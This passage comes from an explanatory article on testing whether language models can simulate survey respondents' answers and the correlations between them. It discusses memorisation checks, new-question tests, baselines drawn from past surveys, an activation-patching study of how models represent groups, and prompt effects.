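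The language models' success may also have little to do with Lithuania. Three of the four questionnaires are international, and answers to them may correlate in much the same way everywhere. Fitting a copula to employees' answers in another country and scoring it against the Lithuanian answers would test this. If that copula did as well as the language models, the models' score would not be evidence that they had information specific to Lithuanians.

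The profiles made little difference to some scores. Adding the same 11 facts to the copula did not improve its overall score on people it had not been fitted to. Removing the profile from the language models' prompts lowered their score by 0.18 on average, but made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-nano. The prompts still told these three models to answer as a Lithuanian employee, so they may have used that fact, but they did not need the details in the profile.

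### Results the model may have read

A survey's results may also have been in a model's training data. The model could then reproduce them from that data, which would be little evidence that it can predict answers to new questions or account for changes in opinion.

To test whether models had memorised the questions, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked each one to recite items from the Lithuanian questionnaires, either by number or after seeing the preceding item. The model with the best recall reproduced 4.7 percent of the items nearly word for word, and 22 of the 37 models reproduced none. Recall was unrelated to the overall score. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the Lithuanian text, but they could still have read about how the answers correlate. Research on these questionnaires exists in English, and one model that could not recite the Lithuanian items listed some in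 English.

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey. They found weak results for subgroups and grounds to doubt the reasoning behind the models' answers on policy. As their title suggests, a model can reach a correct answer by inference about the person, from memory or from a stereotype, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

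Testing a model on new questions ensures that it can't have memorized the results. In December 2025, the polling company Verasight asked researchers to submit questions for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* It put the questions to 2,000 American adults and had a language model predict each person's answers from their demographic traits. The simulated answers did not match the patterns in people's answers on either political or non-political questions. But the report compares the share of people giving each answer, and does not test correlations.

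Even new questions can resemble old ones. Someone who has read ten surveys on gun control can guess how another question on the subject will correlate with party. Two harder tests would be to ask new questions on subjects that pollsters rarely cover, and to compare the new correlations with those of the most similar published questions.

### Would the answers change?

A single survey can't show whether a model's answers would change with the group's opinions. One substitute is to compare different groups. Another is to compare the same group at two dates, which requires two surveys with the same questions and a simulation for each date. The formula for the right and wrong group also works here, with the earlier and later surveys replacing groups A and B.

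The change in correlation between two surveys has to be large enough to measure. With 1,000 people in each survey, the estimated change in one correlation has a standard error of about 0.045, not much less than the whole rise that Baldassarri and Gelman found among Americans between 1972 and 2004. A researcher would have to average over many pairs of questions or choose a period in which the correlations changed more.

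The dates also matter because the model may have memorized both surveys if they predate its training cutoff. If the second survey came after the cutoff, the model can't track the change unless the researcher supplies recent information, such as news reports or politicians' speeches. The test then measures whether the model draws the right conclusions from that information, which is probably more useful to someone who wants to use a model between surveys.

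*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares models with several waves of the World Values Survey, which has kept most of its questions the same. It measures how closely models agree with people's opinions in each wave, but doesn't test whether models follow changes in the correlations between those opinions. Williams and colleagues, Barrie and Cerina, Bang and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues do compare correlations, but they use surveys from only one date for each set of questions, so they don't test this either.

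Any such test should include a baseline that repeats the older survey's correlations, because most of them may still be right. *Matching-LLM* (2024) shows how well old data can do by simulating American and Chinese respondents with a language model, with past survey data, or with both. The scores below are for pairs of questions on social values, trust and ethical norms in the United States.

| Method | Pairs that fully match the human pattern | Average difference from the human correlation |
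|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 15 of 19 | |
| Past surveys only | 23 of 30 | 0.178 |
| Both | 23 of 30 | 0.141 |

Only 19 of the 30 correlations could be computed for the language model alone. Past surveys alone matched the pattern on about as large a share of pairs, and their correlations could be computed for all 30. Adding the language model to the past surveys brought the size of the correlations closer to the human ones but did not increase the number of matching pairs. A model can therefore do well on most pairs with information that is years out of date, and only the pairs whose correlations changed can show whether it has tracked the group.

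Experiments offer a quicker way to change opinions. Bang and colleagues' spending survey comes from a study that gave some respondents one of four framings of the issue. This let the researchers check whether simulated answers shifted the way people's did. Using personas with stable individual opinions only partly improved the match. However, a framing effect is a reaction to a particular message, so a model could predict it from the message without tracking how a group's opinions develop.

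### Group information that the answers don't use

A more direct approach is to look inside the model for information about the group. Robbani's *Readable, Faithful, Used* does this for Mistral-7B and finds that a model can contain accurate information about how groups differ but use little of it in its answers.

Robbani measured how far apart 169 groups, each defined by two traits, were in their real answers to Pew Research Center polls. He then gave the model a description of each group and recorded its *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, at 1,089 places. Of these, 1,024 were attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. If groups with similar opinions also have similar activations at some place, the activations there form a kind of map of the groups.

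The best maps were fairly accurate. Distances between groups in the activations correlated with the real distances at up to about 0.63, after a correction for choosing the best of many places. The match was closest for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, and weakest for race and religion, at 0.21 to 0.32. One attention head had a significant match for all six pairs of traits. Qwen3-8B, another open model, had a similar map.

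To see whether the answers depend on this information, Robbani replaced activations for one group with those for another, a technique called *activation patching*. After correction for multiple tests, replacing the output of all 32 heads in one layer moved the answers significantly towards the second group's real answers in only one case, for groups defined by race and ideology. This shift was 42 percent as large as the shift from changing the whole identity in the prompt, which was only about 0.018, a small fraction of the model's error. For education and income, where the map was among the most accurate, no layer had a reliable effect.

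An accurate map inside a model is therefore not evidence that the model tracks the group, because tracking depends on its answers. The map does suggest that some failures come from how the model uses its information and could be repaired without new survey data. Robbani used a simple statistical model to predict each group's answers from one head's activations, and these predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the real answers than the language model's own. But they hardly improved the ranking of groups on any particular question, so most of the gain was in predicting how people in general would answer.

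He patched only Mistral-7B, one layer at a time, and read its answers from the probabilities of the option letters. A larger model, or the same one writing freely, might use the information more. The experiments also covered only single questions. Nobody has yet shown whether a model internally represents how opinions correlate within a group, or whether changing that representation would change the simulated correlations.

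### Failing the test while tracking the group

A model can also fail the test even though it has the right information. This happens most often when researchers draw each answer separately, which removes any link between answers that the persona doesn't produce. Letting the model see its earlier answers removes this limit, but *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) argues that it can also distort the relationships between answers. If a model fails under one procedure, researchers should try the other before concluding that it lacks the information.

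Other details of the prompt also affect the results. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the questionnaire into 12 calls, one model's average scores moved by up to 1.26 standard deviations. Asking the questions in English moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the simulation did. Presenting the profile as a paragraph, which also left out two facts, changed the overall score by 0.05 for the typical model and by 0.20 for the most sensitive one.

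A model that exaggerates correlations fails differently. The second simulation in the two-group example had large errors, but its correlations still tracked the differences between the groups. A researcher could have used it to find out which group links climate policy more closely to taxes, but not to estimate how many people support both policies.

Finally, a group's opinions may be so weakly linked that the test can't distinguish a good simulation from a bad one. Suppose the true correlations in a group are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. The correlation matrices from two samples of 1,000 people would then correlate at only about 0.47, and those from two samples of 155 people at about 0.12. A perfect simulation of the same size would do no better, so a low score wouldn't count against a model. A small error wouldn't count in its favour either, because independent random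 answers would also have correlations near zero and therefore a small error. Researchers can recognise such groups by checking whether a second sample of people matches the first much better than shuffled answers do. If it doesn't, they can't use the test to tell whether a model tracks that group.
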